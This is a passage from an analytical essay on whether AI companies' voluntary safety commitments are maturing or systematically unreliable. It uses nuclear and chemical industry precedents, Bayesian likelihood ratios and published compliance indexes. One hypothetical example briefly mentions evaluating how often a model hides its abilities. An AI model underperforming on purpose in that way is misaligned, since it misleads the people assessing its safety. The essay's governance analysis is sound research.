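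A framework could be a useful draft for a law even if the company that wrote it broke it, so this argument does not depend on companies keeping their promises. For the same reason, the new laws are only weak evidence that voluntary commitments are becoming more reliable. Wildeford does not expect voluntary practice to be enough. He points out that airlines had decades to develop their standards, while AI models can go from guessing at a task to beating people at it in two or three years. He adds that industries usually learn from accidents, but a sufficiently bad AI accident might leave nobody able to learn from it.

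### The nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear power is the best historical case of self-regulation that matured. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which King and Lenox credit for the industry's success. Rees tells INPO's history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at one company's plant could ruin them all.

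The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil drilling. INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each nuclear site every two years. Some were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from other utilities. They spent two weeks at the plant and graded it from 1 to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives in a private room and read out everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

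Utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer, which they own, charged lower premiums for plants with better grades and would probably have dropped a utility that left INPO. INPO reported serious problems to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant or take away its licence.

INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, took years to become powerful. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and the federal regulator eventually ordered a shutdown. A panel assembled by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO was nine years old by then, while AI companies have had safety frameworks for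 about three years.

The nuclear industry's safety record improved considerably. The commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in its measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every utility joined, leaving no similar plants for comparison, and the government also tightened its rules after 1979. Safety also saved utilities money. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

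INPO has had failures too. Lochbaum (2008) noted that its standards are stricter than the regulator's, so any plant that breaks the regulator's rules must have fallen below INPO's standards first. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio nevertheless deteriorated until it had a near miss. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in a presentation on its success.

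The accident record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme offers some support for this case, although the programme did not reduce pollution on average. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, suggest that it reduced accidents by directing executives' attention to safety, partly because the heads of leading companies pressured laggards at regional meetings.

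Members had more accidents than non-members, about 1.6 a year per 100 plants against 1.1. To isolate the effect of membership, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran needed a factor that made a company more likely to join without affecting its accidents. They used the share of its pollution that came from hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these, so the programme's pollution rules cost less for companies with a higher share. They estimated that members would have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants if they had stayed out, compared with 1.3 as members.

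That is the source of the 69% reduction, which holds only if members would otherwise have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a fairly loose standard, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's other method gave a much smaller estimate, which is easier to believe. They concluded that self-regulation works best as a complement to government rules.

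### Whether AI companies have the same conditions

AI companies may also suffer for each other's failures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that a catastrophe at one developer could turn the public against the whole industry, much as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power. All the companies would therefore have a reason to set up something like INPO, but each might leave the work to the others, since even a careless company would benefit from its rivals' precautions. The nuclear utilities overcame this problem only after Three Mile Island.

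The nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Trout thinks it has a very long way to go. An article in Lawfare notes that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful that such groups can use the companies' expertise. Their paper, *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draws lessons for these groups from aviation and nuclear power.

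Insurers do not yet provide much pressure. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurers mostly cover the risks of advanced AI unintentionally, under general policies whose prices do not account for those risks. A mutual insurer for the leading developers has been proposed but does not yet exist. AI developers also do not need a revocable operating licence, as nuclear plants do.

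Inspection by competitors would also be harder in AI than in nuclear power. Nuclear utilities used a few well-known designs, so an engineer from one company could inspect another's plant without learning many valuable secrets. The oil spill commission doubted that drilling companies would be as willing to let competitors inspect them. AI companies have even more secrets to protect, and OpenAI would probably not let Google's engineers spend two weeks studying its unreleased models.

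New companies can weaken even an established system. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others, Oklo, hopes to join, and three more said only that they might. A former official of the regulator told Camacho that newcomers are especially likely to question anything that does not directly help them make money. If INPO has trouble with newcomers after more than 40 years, AI companies should expect more of it.

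Governments and companies could create some of the missing conditions. INPO's history therefore supports the forecast that AI self-regulation will mature if a regulator and insurers back it, but gives little reason to think companies will manage it alone.

### Putting a date on improvement

INPO is also a favourable example for self-regulation. The oil spill commission described a voluntary programme from 2004 in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator's chairman ended it in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it fundamentally flawed. Until the crash, its defenders could have said that the programme was young and still improving, and nobody could have proved them wrong.

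The view that AI self-regulation is still maturing can also fit any record unless it specifies a date or rate of improvement. Its supporters can count kept promises as progress and excuse broken ones because the practice is young. Karnofsky hopes for policies with "growing positives and shrinking negatives", but he gives neither a date nor a rate.

The claim that self-regulation is improving becomes testable when its proponents specify a rate. Suppose companies miss 40% of their demanding duties this year. If practice removes 30% of the remaining shortfalls each year, they will miss about 14% in three years (0.4 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.14). If it removes only 5% a year, they will still miss about 34%. Someone who predicts improvement without giving a rate can claim success in either case, but only the faster rate would give a government much reason to wait.

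A company could improve at every duty while its overall score stays flat, because each generation of models brings new abilities and therefore new rules, and the first attempt at any rule is likely to go badly. Defenders can fairly ask observers to follow the same duty from one model to the next. They should also expect first attempts to get better, because a company that has learned to write rules should write better new ones.

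Those who argue that AI self-regulation is still maturing should say in advance what they think causes a shortfall. If they blame a rule's wording, they should expect a clearer rule to change the company's behaviour. If they blame a lack of staff and methods, they should expect performance to improve once the company has both. If they call a target unworkable, they should say whether it is impossible or merely expensive, and what protection will replace it. A shortfall that persists after the proposed fix should count against their view, as should a revision that only removes the duty.

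Pause commitments are the hardest to improve through practice, because learning needs repetition. Anthropic's classifiers improved under constant attack, and INPO's inspectors visited several plants a year, but a company may have to decide whether to hold back a finished model only once in several years. Karnofsky does not expect practice to solve this. He believes that no leading developer will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Anyone more optimistic should name a date by which they expect a company to accept a long and expensive delay, and agree to change their mind if none has done so by then.

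## How to tell which reading an observation supports

Suppose a developer misses the deadline for a safety test. People who think AI self-regulation is systematically unreliable expected lapses like this, and so did people who think it is still maturing. Both groups can count the missed deadline as confirmation, so it does little to show which of them is right.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) used fever as an example of evidence that fits several explanations. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause fever. Heuer thought intelligence analysts tended to pick the explanation they found most likely and then check whether the evidence fitted it. It usually did, but they overlooked how well it also fitted the alternatives.

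His remedy, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, is a grid with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis. If it fits all of them equally well, the analyst deletes it because it can't help them choose between the hypotheses.

### The likelihood ratio

Probabilities make the comparison more exact. In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) explain how to apply them to evidence that historians and political scientists use, such as interviews and news reports. The analyst assumes that one hypothesis is true and estimates how probable the observation would be, then does the same for the rival. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under the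 first hypothesis than under the rival.

If an observation has a 40% chance of occurring under systematic unreliability and a 20% chance under growing pains, the ratio is 2 in favour of unreliability. The rule for changing one's mind is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who began at even odds (1 to 1) should move to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67% if these are the only two possibilities.

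How strongly an observation supports one reading over the other depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two readings. If it is 90% likely on both, the ratio is 1 and it supports neither, however striking it looks. An observation that is 3% likely on one reading and 1% likely on the other favors the first by a ratio of 3, even though it is unlikely on both.

The ratio also depends on which rival is in the comparison. Fairfield and Charman imagine that police find a murder suspect's glove at the scene. If the only other possible killer is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against the suspect. It is much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. Similarly, a broken promise that was expensive to keep may favour systematic unreliability over growing pains, but it can't distinguish systematic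 unreliability from the cost-dependent reading, because both predicted it.

People will disagree about the starting odds. Fairfield and Charman suggest beginning with equal odds, or reporting only the ratios so that readers can apply them to their own starting odds. Suppose the evidence as a whole has a ratio of 1/3. A person who began at 4 to 1 for unreliability should move to 4 to 3, and one who began at 1 to 4 should move to 1 to 12. They would still disagree, but both would have moved towards growing pains by the same factor.

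### What each reading predicts

King and Lenox designed their study of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as this kind of test between two theories. Members would cut their emissions faster than non-members if peer pressure and shared know-how worked, and more slowly if companies joined to escape scrutiny. The table sets out competing predictions for AI companies in the same way.

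| Observable | Systematic unreliability | Growing pains | Cost-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where lapses cluster | In expensive duties | In new or hard-to-measure duties | In expensive duties |
| Same lapse after exposure | Recurs | Stops once the company has had time to fix it | Recurs only if the fix is expensive |
| Direction of rule changes | Mostly looser | Clearer and more workable, some looser and some stricter | Cheap duties stricter, expensive ones looser |
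| Timing of rule changes | Loosened shortly before a model reaches the threshold | Revised after staff have tried the rule | Expensive duties loosened shortly before the threshold |
| Trend against a fixed standard | Flat, or gains that fade | Rising, including on expensive duties | Rising on cheap duties, flat on expensive ones |
| Experienced companies and newcomers | Little difference under equal pressure | Experienced companies do better | Experienced companies do better on cheap duties only |
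| Improvement and legal duty | Begins only once law compels it | Begins before | Begins before on cheap duties, after on expensive ones |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that two hypotheses differ in empirical content only if they assign different probabilities to some possible observation. In the table, only cheap duties distinguish systematic unreliability from the cost-dependent reading, while expensive duties distinguish both from growing pains.

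Testing the prediction about the burden of commitments requires a way to measure that burden. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers one from the study of treaties, where scholars have had a very similar argument. One school blamed most treaty violations on vague wording, limited capacity and events that governments could not control. Downs and colleagues replied that governments mostly keep treaties that require little of them. They measured what a treaty requires by how far a state must depart from what it would have done without the treaty. In their model of a tariff agreement, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to protect a 5% cut, but a cut of about 37% requires the threat of a permanent trade war.

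Expensive duties in AI are often new as well, so a company's failure to meet one may come from poor incentives or from inexperience. Duties that are expensive but familiar, or new but inexpensive, make the cause easier to identify. Suppose one rule requires a company to wait thirty days between finishing its tests and releasing a model, and another requires it to estimate how often the model hides its abilities. Waiting takes no skill but costs a month of sales, so a company that cuts the wait short probably has an incentive problem. The estimate might cost little, but the company may not know how to make a good one. If it does this badly, it probably needs practice.

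Downs and colleagues make a similar comparison with the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s. The treaty left the term "naval base" undefined, so confusion might explain some of Japan's fortifications in the Pacific, but not why the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20% larger than announced.

If outsiders point out that a company published its test results late, and the company is late again with its next model, inexperience becomes a less plausible explanation because the company knew about the problem. This inference holds only if the company had time to fix the problem and the second lapse is the same as the first. A bad company can also repeat its lapses in an otherwise healthy industry. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) found that American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act were less likely to carry out their commitments to regulate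 themselves if they had poor compliance records. Repeated lapses at several companies are therefore better evidence of a common incentive than repeated lapses at one.

A single improvement after exposure is weak evidence too. King and Lenox found that the dirtiest chemical companies tended to improve fastest the following year, and noted that chance could be part of the reason. A plant that has an accidental spill one year will probably look better the next, even if nobody there has learned anything.

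An observer can judge the direction of a rule change by checking whether the new text allows anything the old one forbade. Some loosening is expected if self-regulation is still maturing, but if a company removes a rule without replacing it, incentives are the more likely explanation.

Incentives should lead a company to loosen a rule shortly before a model reaches the rule's threshold, because that is when complying becomes a burden. But that may also be when staff first read the rule closely and notice its faults, so loosening it then is only modest evidence that incentives drove the change. Tightening a rule just before it applies is harder to explain by incentives, because the company will soon have to meet the stricter requirement.

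The fixed standard in the fifth row has to score cheap and expensive duties separately. Suppose a company has eight cheap duties and two expensive ones. In the first year it meets four cheap duties and no expensive ones, for a score of 40%. In the third year it meets all eight cheap duties and still no expensive ones, for a score of 80%. The growing-pains reading predicts a rising score, but the cost-dependent reading also fits this record, because all the improvement is in cheap duties.

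If inexperience is the problem, experienced developers should regulate themselves better than newcomers. But this comparison is hard to interpret, because experienced developers may also be richer, and those at the frontier may lose more by delaying a release. Newcomers can also copy policies and tools that took others years to develop, so a small gap could mean either that experience doesn't help or that its lessons spread quickly. A better comparison is between today's newcomers and the older companies when they were new. If today's newcomers start from a higher level, the industry has probably learned something, though it may still break promises that are expensive to keep.

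Improvement that begins before any legal duty supports the view that self-regulation is still maturing, provided companies did not already expect a law. If a legislature passes a law in March that takes effect the following January, and companies improve in October, they were already under pressure from the law when they improved. The relevant date is therefore when companies could first see that a law was likely. Improvement that follows a law is also ambiguous. Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to carry out voluntary commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Regulatory scrutiny can apparently help a company keep a promise it made for its own reasons.

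### A worked example

Consider four invented observations, with rough probabilities for two of the readings:

| Observation | If systematically unreliable | If growing pains | Ratio for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company skips a costly security test before a launch | 40% | 20% | 2 |
| A newspaper reports that an unnamed developer cut its security checks short | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| A company announces that it takes safety seriously | 95% | 95% | 1 |
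| A company delays a finished model for three months to repair its safeguards | 10% | 30% | 1/3 |

If the odds start even, the skipped test moves them to 2 to 1 in favour of unreliability, and the newspaper report moves them to 3 to 1. The announcement doesn't change them. The delay brings them back to 1 to 1, because 2 × 1.5 × 1 × 1/3 = 1. Only the delay favoured growing pains, but it was strong enough evidence to cancel the two observations that favoured unreliability.

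Now suppose that the unnamed developer in the newspaper is the company that skipped the test. The ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent once a reading is assumed to be true, and these are not. Fairfield and Charman instead ask how probable each new item is given everything already counted. Once an observer knows about the skipped test, the newspaper report of it is about equally likely on either reading, so its ratio drops from 1.5 to 1. The product becomes 2 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 2/3, so the odds of unreliability are now 2 to 3 and its probability falls from 50% to 40%.

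A third reading can become the most probable even if no single observation favors it over both of the others. In this hypothetical example, all three readings start out equally likely. Companies first improve at cheap duties, which is 20% likely on systematic unreliability and 60% likely on each of the others. Then a company breaks an expensive promise, which is 60% likely on systematic unreliability, 30% on growing pains and 60% on the cost-dependent reading. Multiplying gives 12%, 18% and 36%, or odds of 2 to 3 to 6. The cost-dependent reading now has a probability of about 55%, because it tied for the best fit both times, while each of the others fit one observation less well.

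Ratios like these are small. Fairfield and Charman suggest expressing them in decibels, as with sound. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice. They would call evidence decisive at about 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1. Reaching that level would take ten independent observations, each with a ratio of 2 and all supporting the same reading (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

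The probabilities involve a lot of guesswork, as Fairfield and Charman admit. Other scholars have questioned whether the method is worth the trouble, and *Understanding Bayesianism* is a reply to some of them. A sensible precaution is to use a range. If the skipped test could have a ratio anywhere from 1.5 to 3, the final odds in the corrected example lie between 1 to 2 and 1 to 1. Growing pains is at least as likely throughout that range, so an observer can trust the direction of the result more than the exact odds. If the ratio could have been anywhere from well below 1 to well above it, the evidence would not have favoured either reading.

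### Where the inference goes wrong

Counting one event several times is probably the easiest mistake to make. When a company weakens a rule, journalists report it, campaigners write an open letter and a ratings group lowers the company's grade. Someone collecting evidence may then count three failures. The mistake can also favour the company, if someone counts one new safeguard three times because it appears in a blog post, a safety report and an interview. A second account is still useful when the first left doubt about whether the event happened.

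Comparing scores made under different standards can suggest a trend where none exists. Suppose a company keeps six of its ten promises, then deletes the four it broke. The next year it behaves as before and scores six out of six. If a stricter grader instead adds five demanding questions, and the company fails all of them, the same conduct earns six out of fifteen. Downs and colleagues describe a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras switched to easier pieces.

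The remedy is to judge every year against the same list of duties. King and Lenox counted only the 246 chemicals that stayed on the official register throughout their study. They also avoided using relative scores to judge the whole industry's progress, because the average position can't improve even when individual companies move ahead of their competitors. A ranking would look the same whether all companies were getting safer or all were getting more dangerous.

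A missing test result is harder to interpret than a published score. If a company publishes nothing about a test, a critic may assume it never ran the test, and a supporter may assume all went well. Heuer lists other reasons why expected evidence may be missing: outsiders may not normally be able to observe the event, somebody may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' policies, could not determine from published documents alone whether the companies did what they had promised.

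If companies that ran the test would stay silent 80% of the time, and companies that skipped it would stay silent 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so silence is only weak evidence of a breach. But if a company promised to publish the result within a month and didn't, it broke that promise whether or not it ran the test.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that developers judge their own compliance, so an explicit statement by the company may not be much better evidence than silence. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating testimony as the fact that a source made a claim, and asking how likely that source would be to make the claim if it were false. A company would probably say it followed its rules under any of the readings, but it would be unlikely to admit to a breach that never happened.

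Famous cases can mislead even when every account of them is accurate. Suppose 100 duties fall due in a year and companies meet 90 of them. Journalists cover eight of the ten breaches but only nine of the 90 duties that companies met. A newspaper reader would see 17 stories, eight of them about breaches, and might conclude that companies breach nearly half their duties. Someone who relied on company blogs might conclude that they breach almost none. Reviewers can avoid both errors by listing every duty that fell due, including the dull ones, before they find out which ones companies met.

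The last mistake is to explain every outcome after the fact, which believers in either main reading can easily do. Assigning probabilities beforehand makes this harder, because they must add up to 100% across all possible outcomes. If systematic unreliability makes it 70% likely that a company will loosen a given rule, the chances that it will tighten the rule or leave it alone total only 30%. Anyone who counts loosening as a successful prediction for that reading has to count tightening as a failed one.

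Supporters of the cost-dependent reading, like those who argue from incentives, therefore have to sort the duties by cost before looking at the results. In his closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer advises people who think they already know the answer to ask what would change their minds and then look for it.

Sometimes none of the listed explanations is right. A company might delay a model because it is short of computer chips, and observers might mistake the delay for restraint. Fairfield and Charman advise anyone who thinks of a new explanation partway through the analysis to add it to the list, assign fresh starting odds and go through all the evidence again.

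## What compliance scores and grades can show

Several groups have scored AI companies against a common list of questions, which avoids judging the whole industry by its most famous failures. One team scored companies on the White House pledges, another scored the wording of their safety frameworks, and an advocacy group has graded their safety practices four times since 2024. All three rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, so their scores are better evidence about easy duties, such as writing a report, than about demanding ones, such as delaying a model's release.

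### Scores on the White House pledges

Jennifer Wang and three colleagues did the first of these studies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest and attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' vague wording.

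The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13%.

The abstract of the published conference version gives the average as 52%. The difference seems to come from the scores of two companies. The company scores listed in the paper's text add up to 252 points out of 480 (52.5%), while its detailed table has 256 (53.3%). Palantir accounts for three of the four extra points, all for protecting model weights. Scoring Palantir differently also moves the average for that pledge by six percentage points, from 17% in the abstract, with 11 companies at zero, to 23% in the table, with ten at zero.

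On either figure, protecting model weights had the lowest score of any pledge. If the case from incentives is right, companies should keep promises that protect their own business, so this result is odd. The score probably understates how well they keep this one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might weaken its security by describing it, and that some signatories largely don't develop models. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with none.

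The watermarking score has the opposite problem. It averaged 92%, but half of the companies received full marks even though they made no models that produce sound or images and so had little or nothing to watermark. Leaving out the 32 points that those eight companies earned for watermarking would lower the overall average to 50%.

The pattern of lapses is more informative than the average score. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published the results of safety evaluations, and only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every danger listed in the pledge on testing. This contrast is probably about as likely if the cause is incentives as if it is growing pains, so it does little to help us choose between them. Companies have an incentive to describe a model's abilities, which helps advertise it, and to say less about its dangers, which may put customers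 off. But safety evaluations were also newer and harder to do well in 2024.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed that September. The gap is weak evidence that practice improves compliance, because the first group had only a two-month head start and both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. Inflection signed in July and scored only 37%, which supports their suspicion. The other six July signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, so the study can't separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the forum or being a large developer.

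The study is also a single snapshot. It can't show whether companies were getting better, which is the main thing the growing-pains reading predicts.

### Scores for the wording of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, scored the promises in twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

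Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues say that such low scores may be natural in a field this new, since the industries that supplied the criteria have had decades of practice. They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the provisions that had earned the best score on each criterion. Inexperience is a good explanation for the remaining 46 points, because no company had yet written anything that would earn them, but it is a weaker explanation for why companies lack provisions they could copy from a competitor's website.

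The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors and executives in charge of risk, yet seven of the twelve AI companies scored zero for internal audit and eight scored zero for a chief risk officer or equivalent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt known governance practices. In risk analysis the best available practice reached only 39%, and they suggest there may be little to adopt, probably because some of the necessary methods don't exist yet.

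Incentives explain the gap in governance somewhat better than inexperience does. A company like Google can easily afford an auditor, but an independent one might object to a profitable launch. However, most of these frameworks were less than two years old, and some companies may not have got round to appointing an auditor. A likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of systematic unreliability seems reasonable.

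The 54% figure may also overstate what a leading developer could promise. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score came from a company outside the leading five. A company whose models are far from a dangerous threshold can write an ambitious rule with little risk of having to follow it.

The most important finding for judging the record is that the frameworks are vaguely worded. Stelling and colleagues found it hard to tell from them what a company would do, whether its planned response would be adequate, or whether it had kept its commitments. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify. If a framework states that a company "may" pause when it considers this appropriate, almost nothing the company does will count as a breach, so a clean record is poor evidence of restraint.

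### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

Only one of the three efforts, the Future of Life Institute's index, has followed companies over time. It began with the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and continued with July and December editions of the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and a July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its staff gather company documents, test results, news reports and survey answers. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, and the institute averages the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

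| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
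| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

OpenAI gained the most. It overtook Google DeepMind in July 2025, partly because it had published a whistleblower policy, become more transparent and answered the institute's survey, according to *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025). Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth in July 2026, after publishing a more detailed framework and testing its models more. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. It didn't return the survey, and reviewers criticised it for thin testing and over reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

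The six companies graded in every edition averaged 1.25 in 2024, 1.57 and 1.74 in the two 2025 editions, and 1.63 in 2026. The average for all graded companies was 1.25 in the first edition and 1.27 in the latest because the newcomers scored badly, so that average does not reflect the six companies' improvement.

Even the average for the same six companies doesn't reliably show a trend, because the test kept changing. The first edition had 42 indicators. The December 2025 edition kept 32 of the 34 indicators from the July edition and added three. One of the three was whether a company had endorsed the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The 2026 edition added safety incidents and military use.

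The graders changed too, and only four people sat on all four panels. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can recalculate the scores from those four reviewers' grades alone. If one of seven reviewers were replaced by someone who graded every company a point lower in every area, each company's score would fall by about 0.14 (1 ÷ 7) even if no company had changed. That is larger than any change in the top three companies' scores between the last two editions, which was 0.07 at most. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 was still enough to lower its grade from a C+ to a C.

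DeepSeek's scores suggest that grading can be even noisier than that. They nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half. From December 2025 the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, which may account for some of the rise. But reviewers had the same kind of summary in 2026, when the scores fell.

The rise from 1.25 to 1.74 during the first year is too large to dismiss as noise, but much of it came from disclosure. Anthropic's grade for sharing information rose from a D+ to an A-, which added about 0.4 points to its overall score, roughly three-quarters of its total gain. OpenAI's rose from a D- to a B. Grades for safety frameworks also rose at all six companies, three of which had published no framework by the first edition. But grades fell at four of the six companies in the area that covers actual harms and models' performance in safety tests.

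This pattern fits the cost-dependent reading well, because companies improved at publishing information, which costs little, while the evidence on outcomes was mixed. The growing-pains reading fits nearly as well, since it also predicts better disclosure in the early years. Systematic unreliability fits less well, though it is consistent with gains that fade, and scores stopped rising in 2026.

A combined grade can also hide the loss of a demanding commitment. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from a C+ to a B- between December 2025 and July 2026, although the company dropped its pause commitment during that time and reviewers condemned the change. The framework's other merits, such as clearer risk tiers and outside reviews, were enough to raise the overall grade, but a government that cared mainly about pauses would have lowered it.

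Companies also did badly on another expensive practice, trials that compare how well human volunteers perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that no company had run one on the flagship model being assessed. Cost is an obvious explanation, but Anthropic fairly complains that models become outdated before a long trial finishes, which suggests a problem with the method as well.

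### The graders' own interests

The Future of Life Institute has a stake in the result. When it released the July 2025 edition of the index, its president, Max Tegmark, said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for binding safety standards. The institute has since launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation. It says it wants the index to counteract commercial incentives by making companies worry about their reputations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several members of the panel also have strong concerns about advanced AI.

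A severe panel would lower every score, so the absolute grades deserve some suspicion. But if the panel were equally severe in each edition, its severity wouldn't make scores rise over time. The rise in 2025 is also a bit more credible because an organisation that says self-regulation has failed has little reason to exaggerate companies' progress. But the organisation does have some reason to show that its index works, and Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies.

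Mistral, which came last in 2026, objected that the index penalises open models. Anyone can download Mistral's models, so the company argues that its customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because several indicators suit companies that keep control of their models. One of these covers protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

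But openness doesn't excuse Mistral from its promise at Seoul to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues listed Mistral and Zhipu AI among six companies that had not kept this promise. In July 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the institute found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, had published a framework. Writing one costs little, and both companies had a dozen examples to copy. On either the growing-pains or the cost-dependent reading, they should have done it by then.

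The repeated lapse therefore favours systematic unreliability over both alternatives, by a ratio of perhaps 2 to 1. The ratio would be higher if the leading developers had also lapsed, but all of them have published frameworks. A framework may also restrict Mistral's business more than it seems to, because the company depends on releasing model weights and a serious framework could forbid it from releasing those of a dangerous model.

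### The gap between disclosure and conduct

A company can improve its score without changing how it behaves. Suppose it keeps six of its ten promises every year. In the first year it publishes evidence for three of them, and in the second year for all six. A researcher who scores it from public documents will record a rise from 30% to 60%.

Scores can also be too high for a company that makes good promises and breaks them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues mention this case as a limitation of their method, which scores the text of a framework whether or not the company follows it.

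Independent inspectors could show how closely the documents match what companies do, but few outsiders have the necessary access. Most risk management is voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues noted, so companies largely decide what outsiders may check. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before external testing finished. None of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI scored included a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

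The institute admits that it has to assume companies' official statements are true. It can't assess how well they protect model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose enough. Some of its evidence comes from other sources, including standard safety tests, lawsuits and investigative journalism. That makes the index a better guide to conduct than a score based only on company documents, but reviewers combine this evidence with policies and promises when grading.

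Companies' willingness to answer questions isn't clearly growing either. Only two companies gave substantial answers to the institute's first survey, then five did in both December 2025 and July 2026. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers on how much they disclose, reported that companies engaged with it less in 2025 than in 2024. The index had also changed its indicators to require more useful information, so a fall in its scores wouldn't prove that companies had become more secretive.

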